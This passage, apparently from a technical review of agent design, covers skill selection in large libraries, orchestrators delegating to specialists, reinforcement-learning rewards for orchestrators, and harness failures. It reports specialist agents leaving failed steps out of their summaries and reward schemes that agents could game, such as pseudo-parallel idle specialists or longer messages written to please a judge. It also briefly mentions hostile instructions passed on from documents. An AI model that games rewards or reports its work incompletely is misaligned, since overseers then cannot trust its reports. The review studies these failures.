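| HumanEval | 100% → 100% | 1,400 → 749 | 7.2 s → 3.0 s | 3 → 1 |
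| HotpotQA | 84% → 88% | 4,359 → 1,816 | 11.7 s → 4.6 s | 4 → 1 |

On average, the single agent used 53.7% fewer tokens and 49.5% less time. The HumanEval scores don't show whether the code worked, because Li checked only whether its syntax was valid. The "skills" were sections of one prompt, which the model worked through in a fixed order. A harness that loads SKILL.md files on demand needs extra calls, so it would probably save less.

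### How accuracy falls as the library grows

The compiled agents had only three or four skills each. To test larger libraries, Li wrote 200 artificial skills in 40 categories and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o choose from between 5 and 200 of them. Each task matched one skill, and the model replied only with that skill's identifier. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills, but fell to about 20% with 200. Li fitted the curve

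accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)<sup>γ</sup>),

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy for small libraries, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ determines how steeply it falls. The fit gave κ = 91.8 and γ = 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini, and κ = 83.5 and γ = 1.56 for GPT-4o, with α around 0.97 for both. For GPT-4o-mini, that means an accuracy of about 90% with 20 skills, 72% with 50, 45% with 100 and 20% with 200.

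The fitted accuracy curve falls smoothly, although Li describes this as a phase transition. For GPT-4o-mini, it falls fastest at about 42 skills, well below κ, and has already begun to fall by then. The curve's shape may differ between settings, since *The Router Within* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell with the logarithm of the library size.

Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. If an agent selects a skill ten times, each selection is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60. For a 95% chance of getting all ten right, each selection would have to be right 99.5% of the time. A wrong selection doesn't always ruin the task, because the agent may notice it or manage without the skill.

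Similarity between skills also causes errors. With 20 clearly different skills, both models Li tested chose correctly every time. When half of the 20 were competitors with similar descriptions but different functions, such as `compute_average` next to `calculate_sum`, accuracy fell by 18 to 30%. With ten skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Li's main experiment drew up to five skills from each category, so larger libraries also contained more similar skills. The curve therefore probably overstates the effect of size alone.

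Letting the model choose a group first and then a skill within it raised accuracy in libraries of 60 to 120 skills, from about 45% to between 83% and 85% for GPT-4o-mini, and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. Some of the errors in this test may have been harmless, because the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one of them counted as correct.

Splitting the work among specialists doesn't remove the selection problem, because an orchestrator still has to choose among them by their descriptions. The split can create a hierarchy in which the orchestrator chooses among a few specialists and each specialist chooses among a few skills, but the orchestrator can then make delegation errors.

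### Newer models mostly load too few skills

Li's study covers only the two GPT-4o models. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested six newer models in a more realistic setting, though none were from the second half of 2026. Their agents had to complete SkillsBench tasks and decide along the way which skills to load. The required skills were always installed, alongside up to 1,000 irrelevant ones from a public marketplace. The table shows what share of the required skills the agents loaded.

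| Model | Tasks | No added skills | 1,000 added skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 82 | 79.6% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82 | 78.8% | 40.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82 | 62.3% | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 81.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 77.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 76.2% | 49.3% |

For the three open-weight models, the share of runs that loaded no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. The agents rarely loaded a wrong skill instead. Li's test could not have revealed runs without a skill, because the models had to name one every time. *Skill-Use* (2026) found the same pattern in libraries of up to 30 skills, where most failures were runs without any skill call. Anthropic's claim that an agent can have hundreds of skills without overwhelming its context may be true of the token count, but the agent won't necessarily use them.

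The models could still recognise the right skills. When GLM-5 saw the same list of over 1,000 skills and only had to choose the relevant ones, it picked 82.5% of those required. In a smaller test on ten tasks, Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the names, descriptions and file locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of similar length. The share of required skills loaded rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the list's length was not the main problem. Asking the agents to first plan their use of skills helped less. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control task, loaded only the first, and failed.

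Task success fell more slowly than skill use. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds fell from 51.6% to 38.6% for the open-weight models. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, because a strong model can often solve a task without the skill. A company that tracks only completed tasks could miss that its agents have stopped loading skills. This matters most for skills that contain a rule the model can't guess, such as which accounts need a second approval.

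### Near-duplicates and vague descriptions

Skill authors can make selection easier by writing better descriptions. *SkillSeam* (2026) compared descriptions containing clear yes-or-no conditions with bland ones on 32 tasks. With the bland descriptions, skills conflicted on 30 tasks instead of 3, and the agent loaded an average of 2,061 tokens of skill text instead of 552. Accuracy was only 3.1 percentage points lower, so looking only at final results would again have missed most of the problem. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.7% when descriptions also included notes on what each skill was *not* for.

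A new skill can also interfere with skills that worked before. *Skill++* (2026) studied a growing skill library with a router that could select only a limited number of skills. Similar, generic and duplicate skills caused 70% of the router's errors, either by replacing a required skill or by crowding it out. Rewriting each new skill's description to distinguish it from similar existing skills prevented most of the loss. In the expense-claims agent, the description of a new skill for converting historical prices should make clear that it is not for receipts. Judging by the SkillSeam result, "use for price series from past years" would probably do this better than a warning.

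### Finding skills by text similarity

A harness can also narrow the choice of skills before the agent starts work. It usually turns the task and each skill's description into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and offers the agent only the skills closest to the task. Liu, Chen and Zhang compared this method with a language model that reads the whole list, and with a hybrid in which a model writes several search queries and then chooses from the results. Each method offered the agent at most five skills. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of required skills loaded rose from 27.4% to 58.6% with text similarity, 62.0% with the language model and 67.1% with the hybrid. The hybrid also reduced the average run from 1.97 million tokens to about 554,000.

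With 10,000 irrelevant skills, the whole list was too long for a language model to read, and the hybrid scored 55.2%, compared with 48.5% for text similarity. The researchers recommend choosing skills in advance once a library reaches about a hundred. But the agent then can't load a skill that the search missed, even if it needs that skill later.

Selecting skills is hardest when a task requires several. *SkillRouter* (2026) retrieves skills from a collection of about 80,000 that overlap heavily, and it can read each skill in full, not just the name and description. When *SkillsVote* tested it with a pool of 1,000 skills, its top ten results always included the required skill for tasks that needed only one, but included all the required skills for just 45.1% of tasks that needed several. With the full pool of 79,141, GPT-5.5 found complete sets 16 percentage points more often than SkillRouter,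 though the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did much worse with pools above 50,000. *The Router Within* instead reads the selection from the agent model's internal states, which requires access to the model itself.

### Finding skills through a graph

Text similarity can miss a skill that a task needs but does not mention. A request to "enter this receipt in the accounts" closely matches `post-to-ledger` but not `convert-currency`, which the task also needs if the receipt is in a foreign currency. Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways to use a library's structure. Hierarchical retrieval narrows the search by category, and dependency-aware retrieval uses information about what each skill requires.

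Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Skills*, built a system of the second kind. It is a graph for finding skills, whereas an execution graph sets the order in which selected skills run. An edge leads from one skill to another if the first produces something that the second can use. Other edges mark common workflows, similar skills and alternatives. A search first finds a few skills by meaning and by shared words, which become the seeds. It then spreads their scores through the graph by repeating

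s<sub>new</sub> = αp + (1 − α)T<sup>T</sup>s,

where s holds the current scores, p the seed scores and T the share of its score that each skill passes to each neighbour. The constant α (unrelated to Li's) determines how much of the score returns to the seeds in each round. Suppose that α is 0.5, `post-to-ledger` is the only seed, and scores travel only backwards along the four edges of the expense-claims graph. `post-to-ledger` ends with a score of 0.5, and the other three skills with 0.125 each. If scores travelled only forwards, the other three would get nothing, because no skill comes after `post-to-ledger`. The real system uses both directions and gives the agent at most eight skills.

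*SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model work with the graph directly. A search returns the closest matches, their neighbours and any known conflicts as separate lists, and the model decides what to load. It can also search again during the task, and add or correct edges based on what happened. The table gives the average reward, in percent, on SkillsBench with a library of 1,000 skills.

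| Model | Whole library | Text similarity | Graph of Skills | SkillDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | 19.3 | 31.0 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 27.4 | 21.5 | 34.4 | 36.8 |

Graph of Skills did better than loading the whole library on all three models, but each figure is an average of only two runs. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the two methods scored about the same at 200 skills, and Graph of Skills did better only from 500 skills upwards. When scores were no longer spread backward through the graph, the reward fell from 34.4 to 25.3, below the 29.3 that the system scored with no spreading. The graph also depends on good documentation, and 59 of the 200 skills in the smallest library had no edges.

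It is less clear that the graph explains SkillDAG's results. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks with a library of just 37 skills, MiniMax M2.7 completed 74 of 140 episodes with Graph of Skills and 94 with SkillDAG. When Bai and colleagues ran SkillDAG without the graph, leaving the model to search only by similarity, it still completed 87. Adding the graph raised this to 89, and letting the model edit the graph raised it to 94. Differences of two or five episodes could be due to chance, so most of the improvement may come from letting the model search for itself.

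The text-similarity baseline may also have been unusually weak. On the same SkillsBench queries, it scored 10.8% for finding required skills among its top five results, while SkillDAG's list of matches, which also uses embedding similarity, scored 78.2%. The two probably embed different text. If so, a library owner might gain more from improving that text than from building a graph.

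## How do meta-agents behave when they direct specialists?

A meta-agent is an agent that designs, selects or directs other agents. Some meta-agents work before a task begins. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a meta-agent writes the code for a new agent, tests it on sample tasks, and adds it to an archive that it consults for its next design. AFlow (2024) also treats workflows as code, but searches for better ones using Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more trials on variants that have scored well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes a later system, MAS-Zero, that refines its designs without any signal of whether the results were correct.

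An orchestrator directs specialists while the task is running. For expense claims, it would read each new claim and decide which specialists to use. It can adapt to a claim that nobody foresaw, but nobody can check its decisions before it makes them. A system like ADAS would instead try several arrangements of specialists on old claims and deliver the best one as a fixed program, which a developer can check in advance, like any execution graph.

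Zhang divides the orchestrator's work into five decisions:

- Whether to start a specialist at all. A receipt in the company's own currency doesn't need a currency specialist.
- Which specialist should get the work.
- What to tell the specialist. Someone converting an amount also needs the currency and the date.
- How to combine the answers, for example when two specialists read different totals from the same receipt.
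- When to stop. The orchestrator can post the entry, check it again, or pass the claim to a person.

MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues, divides the subject differently. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as covering problems of specification, coordination between agents, and verification.

### Deciding whether to delegate

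In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested orchestrators on 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and turning the results into a presentation. Annotators wrote a delegation plan for each task. They favoured delegation where parts of the work could run in parallel, or where a specialist could keep bulky search results out of the orchestrator's context. By this standard, 89 tasks called for specialists, and the orchestrator could efficiently do the other 77 on its own. Each orchestrator could call on a planner, four research specialists, and two specialists that produce documents or change records.

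The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks in which the orchestrator started no specialist. The over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 tasks in which it started at least one. Calls to the planner don't count as starting a specialist. The last column, calculated from these two rates, shows how often the orchestrator and the annotators agreed on whether to delegate across all 166 tasks.

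| Orchestrator | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Same decision as annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 65% |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 53% |

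An orchestrator that always delegated would agree with the annotators on 54% of the tasks. Six of the eight models did only somewhat better, although they delegated at very different rates. GLM-5.3 delegated on 131 tasks and Kimi K3 on 57, yet each agreed with the annotators on 108. The models seem to differ mainly in how readily they delegate, and much less in how well they recognise the tasks that call for it.

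An orchestrator's readiness to delegate also depends on which specialists it has. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only general-purpose helpers for planning, exploring and editing, it under-delegated on 52.8% of the relevant tasks and over-delegated on 9.0%. With the more specialised team in the table, under-delegation fell to 16.8% and over-delegation rose to 57.1%. Its agreement with the annotators barely changed, falling from 67% to 64%. Requiring it to consult the planner first raised over-delegation to 61.0%. A developer can therefore make an orchestrator delegate more by changing the list of specialists, much as descriptions affect which skills an agent loads, but this doesn't improve its choices.

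Choosing the right specialists was harder still. Ding and colleagues scored each orchestrator on how well the specialists it started matched the annotated plan. The score combines the share of started specialists that were in the plan with the share of the plan that the orchestrator covered. GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 51.1%.

### What delegation gains and what it costs

Under-delegation doesn't necessarily make a task fail. In one condition, Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the annotators' plans, so it delegated almost exactly as they recommended. Its success rate was about the same as when it worked alone, but each solved task cost about 3.2 times as much. That figure comes from the published cost score, s / (s + m), where s is the single agent's cost and m is the cost with specialists. A score of 50% means equal costs, and the reported score was 23.6%, so m/s = 0.764/0.236. By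 the same calculation, the longest chain of steps was about 13% shorter, a modest gain in speed.

When the orchestrators made their own decisions, the results depended on the model. Over the whole benchmark, specialists raised Qwen3.8-Max's success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its cost by $1.00 per task. Kimi K3's success rate rose by the same amount, and it spent $0.40 less. GPT-5.6 Sol spent an extra $4.20 per task and solved fewer tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 also did worse at a higher cost.

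Some of these differences may be due to chance or to the orchestrator's different prompt. Ding and colleagues compared each model's results on every task with and without specialists. They classed 625 of the pairs as better with specialists available and 703 as worse. In 305 of the better cases, the orchestrator had done the work itself. Kimi K3 gained 10.2 points, or about 17 tasks, but it delegated on only 11 of them. The tests ran on Kimi Code, a harness from Kimi K3's developer, which may have helped that model.

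When delegation itself made a difference, Ding and colleagues could usually identify why. Moving bulky work into a specialist's context made 148 successful runs cheaper or shorter. Parallel work did the same for 88 runs and turned 41 failures into successes. However, unnecessary delegation made 124 successful runs more expensive. When a task that the single agent had solved failed with specialists, over half the time it was because the orchestrator passed on a specialist's mistake.

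MS-Eval records costs but doesn't hold them equal. Kimi K3 is the only model that looks likely to do better with specialists than as a single agent on an equal budget, since it solved more tasks for less money. For the other models that gained, spending the extra money on a single agent might have helped just as much, for example by allowing a second attempt. Single agents did better in the previous section's equal-budget tests, but those tests rarely involved independent subtasks, where specialists have a better chance.

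Delegation doesn't guarantee better results, even when the subtasks are independent. Stojanovska and colleagues chose tasks that should suit delegation, such as finding the release years of five books or the economic growth rates of four countries. The single agent could search the web, but the orchestrator had to send questions to specialists, which ran on the same model with fresh contexts and returned only their final answers. For five books, the single agent could make up to 10 searches and open up to 15 pages, while the specialists together had twice those limits. The table shows average accuracy on facts from before and after the models' training data ended.

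| Design | Earlier facts | Later facts |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator may delegate or answer from memory | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Compulsory delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of 32 combinations of model, subject and period, and better in 10. The largest drop was GPT-5's, from 89% to 35% on growth rates for 2025. Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, was an exception and did better with compulsory delegation in six of its eight combinations. The sets of later facts had only 12 to 30 prompts each.

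All four models in this test are from 2025, so the size of the loss may be outdated. In MS-Eval, most of the open-weight models from 2026 did better with specialists. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse, so some newer models still have the problem.

### What the specialist is told

The losses on later facts occur partly because orchestrators add wrong details to the questions they pass on. GPT-5 often specified what kind of work a title referred to, such as a novel or a film. When delegation was compulsory, these additions were correct 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for books from 2026. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it sent the specialist a request for the release year of a song with the same title. The specialist returned the song's correct release year, 2015, which was the wrong answer to the user's question.

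A single agent also makes wrong guesses, but less often in this test (37% of GPT-5's additions for the 2026 books were wrong). It sees its search results next to the original question, whereas a specialist sees only the orchestrator's version. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked about a film. The correct book appeared three times in the specialist's search results, but the specialist guessed 1913 and the orchestrator accepted it. Some additions help, so banning them wouldn't be a good remedy. Naming the author of *Sebring*, for example, led a specialist to the right book.

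In many companies, no single agent would have permission to do the whole task. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments, each limited to the tools for its own role. There is no central orchestrator, and any agent can hand work to permitted colleagues. The 300 tasks include handling incidents, updating personnel cases and approving purchases. Three language models judged the operational work by comparing tool calls and database changes with a reference solution.

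The best of 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks, and most completed fewer than half. Strong models often passed more than 80% of the checks on individual roles, so many failures happened between roles. On operational tasks with several stages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the complete tasks. Yu and colleagues describe three recurring failures of delegation:

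- **Missing delegation.** A personnel agent had a task that included sending an email and arranging a meeting. It never made the required hand-off to the agent responsible for communications.
- **Too little information.** An agent asked the knowledge-base specialist to write an article but didn't send the text. The specialist asked for it, and the first agent ended its work without replying.
- **Bad timing.** A developer agent asked the testing agent to edit a file on a branch that didn't exist yet. It created the branch afterwards but never repeated the request.

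An execution graph could have prevented the last two failures. An edge would have delayed the file edit until the branch existed, and a binding would have passed on the article text. But someone has to write a graph before the run, while these agents had to work out the procedure from a description of the business goal.

A mistake early in the chain can also mislead agents that do their own work correctly. In one task, an agent had to update incident INC_051. It searched with the wrong type of identifier, concluded that the incident didn't exist, and created a new one, INC_101. The other agents then updated the personnel case, sent the email and scheduled the meeting, but INC_051 remained unchanged.

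These case studies give no failure rates, so it is unclear which kind of failure is most common. They also have no single-agent comparison, because the permissions rule out a single-agent design. The models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than those in MS-Eval. Over-delegation by GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that newer models may omit fewer hand-offs, but it gives little evidence of whether they pass on the right information at the right time.

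### What comes back from the specialist

An orchestrator saves context by reading only a specialist's final answer, but it can then miss problems the specialist had. In one test by Stojanovska and colleagues, a specialist couldn't open the World Bank's website and didn't mention this in its answer, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that met the same problem. On items where a website had refused access, single agents found the correct answer 73% of the time, compared with 54% when orchestrators had to delegate and 52% when delegation was optional. Hidden errors may not explain the whole gap, because the designs may have been refused access on different items.

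Yu and colleagues found a similar omission in a task that required an email, a meeting and an updated article. The agent used the wrong calendar name, got an error and didn't correct the name. Its closing summary listed the email and the article but left out the failed meeting. An orchestrator that relied on this summary would have no reason to try again. A specialist can also pass on hostile instructions from a document it has read, which is a separate risk of combining components.

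Orchestrators also make the opposite mistake and treat correct answers as doubtful. In the study by Stojanovska and colleagues, orchestrators repeated the question after 6.4% of correct answers about earlier facts and 8.8% of correct answers about later ones. They rejected only 0.2 to 0.3% of correct answers outright. In one such case, a specialist correctly gave 2016 as the publication year of *A Gathering of Shadows*, and the orchestrator replaced it with 2022 from its own memory. Because outright rejection is so rare, the mistake mainly wastes money on repeated questions. Some repetition is reasonable, because the orchestrator can't identify the correct answers in advance.

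Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix two of these problems with extra instructions. Telling specialists to report inaccessible pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on the later growth rates from 43% to 51% with optional delegation and from 35% to 44% with compulsory delegation. Both results were still far below the single agent's 89%. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, from 70% to 62% and from 73% to 64%.

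Agents were also instructed not to repeat searches in different words. The share of repeated searches fell slightly for Qwen3-30B, from 19.4% to 17.7%, but rose for GPT-5, from 4.4% to 6.6%. Returning the specialist's full record would supply the missing information, but also fill the orchestrator's context with the material that delegation was meant to keep out. Returning selected evidence and a list of failures might work better. Stojanovska and colleagues propose this but didn't test it.

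### How developers train orchestrators

A developer can turn an ordinary model into an orchestrator by adding instructions and a list of specialists to its prompt. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model as an orchestrator. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices from high-scoring attempts more likely.

When an orchestrator succeeds, it is hard to tell which of its choices were responsible. If it uses a currency specialist and then posts the claim correctly, the score doesn't show whether it would have succeeded alone, because the orchestrator never tried that from the same point. This is even harder to tell in a long run, where a single score covers hundreds of decisions.

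Zhang describes several ways to narrow this down. Puppeteer keeps the specialists fixed, trains only the orchestrator, and uses a learned critic to judge its decisions. C3 replaces a single message with alternatives and compares the outcomes, which is more informative but requires many extra runs. In a collection of 84 works up to 4 May 2026, Zhang found methods for training each of the first four decisions but none for deciding when to stop. The systems stopped at a step limit or when an outside signal showed they had found the answer.

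The clearest public example of a trained orchestrator is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Creating a specialist is one of the actions that the model learns to take. According to Zhang's account of Moonshot's report, its reward is

r = r<sub>perf</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>r<sub>parallel</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>r<sub>finish</sub>,

where r<sub>perf</sub> measures the result of the task, r<sub>parallel</sub> rewards parallel work, r<sub>finish</sub> rewards specialists for completing their assignments, and λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the weight of the two extra terms.

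The extra terms counter two ways training can fail. In serial collapse, the orchestrator does everything itself and never learns what delegation could achieve. The r<sub>parallel</sub> term counters this by rewarding it for starting specialists. But the orchestrator could earn that reward with specialists that do nothing useful, which is called pseudo-parallelism. The r<sub>finish</sub> term discourages specialists that never complete anything. Moonshot also measures progress in critical steps, which resemble the critical path of an execution graph, the longest chain of dependent steps. Splitting a 12-step job evenly among three specialists working at the same time shortens that chain, but adding two idle specialists doesn't.

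Both weights fall to zero during training, so by the end the model earns reward only for the result. Otherwise it might keep starting specialists just to earn the bonus. Moonshot hasn't published the schedule for the weights or enough other detail to reproduce the training.

Other rewards can cause other problems. If a judge scores the messages between agents, the agents may write longer messages to raise their scores. If each tool call earns a reward, they may make calls they don't need. An orchestrator could also send nearly everything to one specialist. If that specialist happens to do well early in training, it will get more of the work, and the orchestrator will have little chance to learn what the others can do.

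Most published studies train small or medium-sized teams, in runs of 10 to 100 steps. Moonshot reports up to 100 specialists and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 specialists and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. The K2.6 figures come from product material and describe what the system can run. Moonshot hasn't said whether it trained the model on teams of that size. The largest advertised runs are at least 40 times as long as most published ones. Since credit is harder to assign in longer runs, methods that work in papers may work less well at this scale.

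One reason for the gap is the amount of computation that training requires. A common training method runs each task several times and compares the scores, so eight attempts of 4,000 steps each would take 32,000 steps for a single task. Other companies disclose even less about training. Anthropic has described how 16 parallel Claude agents built a C compiler over about 2,000 sessions, and OpenAI has described parallel agents in Codex, but neither has said whether it trains its models to coordinate.

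### Failures in the surrounding software

Orchestrators rely on other software to retry failed work, stop agents that are stuck, and assign repairs. In *Agent Mesh*, Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026) studied 147 incidents on a platform where agents write and test software. They belong to the team that built the platform and diagnosed the incidents, and they recorded the failures as they came up. The study is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it happens elsewhere.

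Software services commonly use a circuit breaker, which cuts off a component after too many errors. It doesn't stop an agent that is stuck but produces no errors. One agent on the platform made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, and the agent stopped only when a person ended the run. The platform now also stops agents that make no progress, for example after four identical calls.

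Progress is difficult to measure, however. One detector compared the names of the checks that failed in each round of repairs. The name stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so the detector always classified the agent as stuck in the third round. In one run, all six components worked at one point, but only three still worked at the end. The agent repairing the most important component had only one missing entry left to fix before its tests would pass.

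Repairs can also go to the wrong agent. In one incident, two components were at fault, but the platform reopened five because all five were connected to the failed test scenario. Three of the agents then damaged code that had been working. After the team changed the platform to trace which step had failed, it reopened only two components in a similar case.

In 12 incidents, the platform's own safeguards blocked correct work. In the most wasteful one, a wrong diagnosis led the safeguard to limit an agent to files that didn't contain the defect. The agent couldn't even read the file that did, and it spent 107 turns without making one accepted change. Stricter controls on specialists can therefore cause failures, so developers need to test that the controls allow correct work as well as block forbidden actions.

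Retries cause a different problem when an action must happen only once, such as posting a claim to the ledger. In ordinary software, a developer can attach a unique key to a request so that the receiving system recognises a repeat. This is harder with agents because they choose their actions during the run, so the developer doesn't know in advance which ones will need a key.

The platform in the study has each agent work on a copy of the files and saves the changes only at the end. If the agent crashes, its unfinished file changes disappear. But this doesn't undo changes to databases, installed packages or event logs outside the copy, or recover the tokens used in model calls. In one incident, a log that nobody had cleared collected 21 events over six attempts. A test that required exactly one event found three and failed. The service was working correctly, so no change to its code could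 have made the test pass.

Shaikh and colleagues propose a ledger that identifies completed actions by their content, so that a restarted agent can skip them. They haven't built it yet, and there is no evidence of how well it would work. The platform already prevents duplicates of its own recovery actions, because its developers foresaw that those might repeat.

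## How can a skill be added, replaced or removed while an agent is running?

Runtime replacement means exchanging a skill without restarting the agent or losing its session. For example, the company may want the expense-claims agent to switch to a new version of `convert-currency` halfway through a batch of receipts. Restarting the agent to exchange the skill's folder would discard open connections, cached exchange rates and unfinished work.

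To replace or remove a skill while an agent is running, the harness must undo whatever the old skill changed around it, such as the tools it registered. Everything that depended on the old skill must switch to a replacement or stop. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) calls the ability to undo a component's changes temporal composability, and the ability to manage its dependencies spatial composability.

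The code editor VS Code runs all its extensions in one shared process and can't unload the code of a single extension, so removing one means restarting the process for all of them. In June 2026 this applied to 87 of the 100 most-installed extensions. Only 7 of the 100 declared a dependency on another extension that doesn't come with the editor.

These problems concern running code. A skill's instructions are harder to remove, because the model may already have read them.

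### Storing each change with its inverse

Shi and colleagues, who work at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek, published a calculus for runtime replacement in August 2026. It is a small formal language for describing components, with proofs about what happens when they come and go. It treats everything that components share as one state, the context Γ (a different thing from a model's context, which is text). A component changes this state through effect functions of the form

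e : Γ → Γ × (Γ → Γ).

An effect function takes the current state γ and returns a new state δ, along with a function g that undoes the change, so that g(δ) = γ.

The inverse only has to work for the state in which the change was made. Suppose `convert-currency` changes a shared rounding setting from three decimals to two. The inverse sets it back to three. A different earlier value would need a different inverse, so the component supplies the inverse when it makes the change.

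The runtime collects the inverses in an accumulator φ, which starts as a function that does nothing and becomes φ ∘ g after each change. After three changes, φ = g<sub>1</sub> ∘ g<sub>2</sub> ∘ g<sub>3</sub>. Composed functions apply from right to left, so the runtime undoes the latest change first. Loading `convert-currency` might involve these steps:

| Step | Change on loading | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
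| 1 | Open a connection to the exchange-rate service | Close the connection |
| 2 | Register the `convert` tool, which uses the connection | Remove the tool |
| 3 | Start a timer that calls the tool every hour to refresh saved rates | Cancel the timer |

To unload the skill, the runtime cancels the timer, removes the tool and closes the connection. If it closed the connection first, the timer could still fire afterwards. Undoing the changes in reverse order also makes the proof simple, because each inverse receives exactly the state that its own change produced. g<sub>3</sub> leads from the third state back to the second, g<sub>2</sub> to the first, and g<sub>1</sub> to the start. If loading fails after step 2, the accumulator contains just the two inverses that the runtime needs.

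For "back to the start", the calculus requires only that no component can detect a difference through the operations available to it, which is called observational equivalence. Individual bytes may still differ. For example, memory that a component has released may have a different layout afterwards.

### Declaring what each component needs

In the calculus, a component is a triple (d, p, e), where d is the set of things it needs, p is the set of things it may provide, and e is its effects. A table σ records what active components currently provide. A component can run if σ contains everything in d, which is written σ ⊨ d.

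The runtime checks this condition again after every change to the table. It activates any component that has just gained the last thing it needs and deactivates any component that has just lost something it needs. It leaves all other components unchanged.

Suppose `convert-currency` provides a service called `converter`, and `post-to-ledger` needs that service to check amounts before posting them. A replacement would then go as follows:

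1. The operator retires the old version of `convert-currency`. This is only a request, and the runtime carries it out.
2. The old version stops counting as a provider, so `post-to-ledger` deactivates. The old version keeps its connection open until `post-to-ledger` has finished shutting down.
3. The old version runs its inverses in reverse order, and the operator removes it.
4. The operator inserts the new version, which loads and provides `converter`.
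5. `post-to-ledger` has everything it needs again and activates.

The other two skills keep running, but the agent can't post claims between steps 2 and 5. The basic calculus allows only one installed component to provide a given service, so the old version has to be removed before the new one is installed. Shi and colleagues suggest a broker as one way around this, a permanent component that provides `converter` and passes each request to one of several versions registered with it. `post-to-ledger` would then depend on the broker and would not have to stop.

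The Agent Skills format has no structured fields for these declarations, so a developer who wanted to manage skills this way would have to add them.

### Changes by other components

Undoing a skill's changes in reverse order is enough if nothing else has changed in the meantime, but in a running agent, other skills will have made changes too. Suppose `convert-currency` changed the rounding setting from three decimals to two, and `post-to-ledger` later changed it from two to zero. Unloading `convert-currency` would set the rounding back to three decimals, although `post-to-ledger` still needs zero.

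Shi and colleagues therefore add an independence condition. Two components are independent if

f ∘ g = g ∘ f

for every change f that one can make and every change g that the other can make, including their inverses. Neither component may affect which inverse the other produces or what it does next. If all the changes are independent of one another, the runtime can apply their inverses in any order and still return to the starting state. It can therefore remove one component's changes and leave the rest in place.

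Event listeners usually meet this condition, because each registration gets its own entry and undoing it deletes only that entry. A chain of filters does not, because each filter alters what the next one receives. Sometimes a detail of the interface determines whether the condition holds. Unix-like systems must give a newly opened file the lowest free number, so a program can tell which of two files it opened first. They may place a block of memory at any free address, so the order of two requests need not matter. If the order of two components does matter, one must declare that it depends on the other.

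The guarantee covers only changes that go through the shared context. If a script in `convert-currency` writes directly to `claim.json`, the runtime doesn't detect the change and has no inverse for it. This is a serious limitation for skills, whose scripts often run as ordinary shell commands. The proofs also assume that each inverse is correct, which the component's author must ensure.

### Why a payment has no inverse

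Some changes can't be undone even if the runtime knows about them. Suppose posting a claim pays an employee 70 euros from an account that contains 1,000 euros. The balance falls to 930 and the bank records a payment. A refund brings the balance back to 1,000, but the bank's records now contain both the payment and the refund. In the calculus, g(δ) ≠ γ. The refund also depends on the employee, who may have spent the money.

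Jia, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host*, state the general rule. A system can guarantee to undo a change only if it alone can modify the place where the change happens, and only if it can restore what was there before. A payment fails both tests. The system can record it, but has only two ways of handling it:

- **Withholding.** The system delays the payment until it has safely stored the state that led to it.
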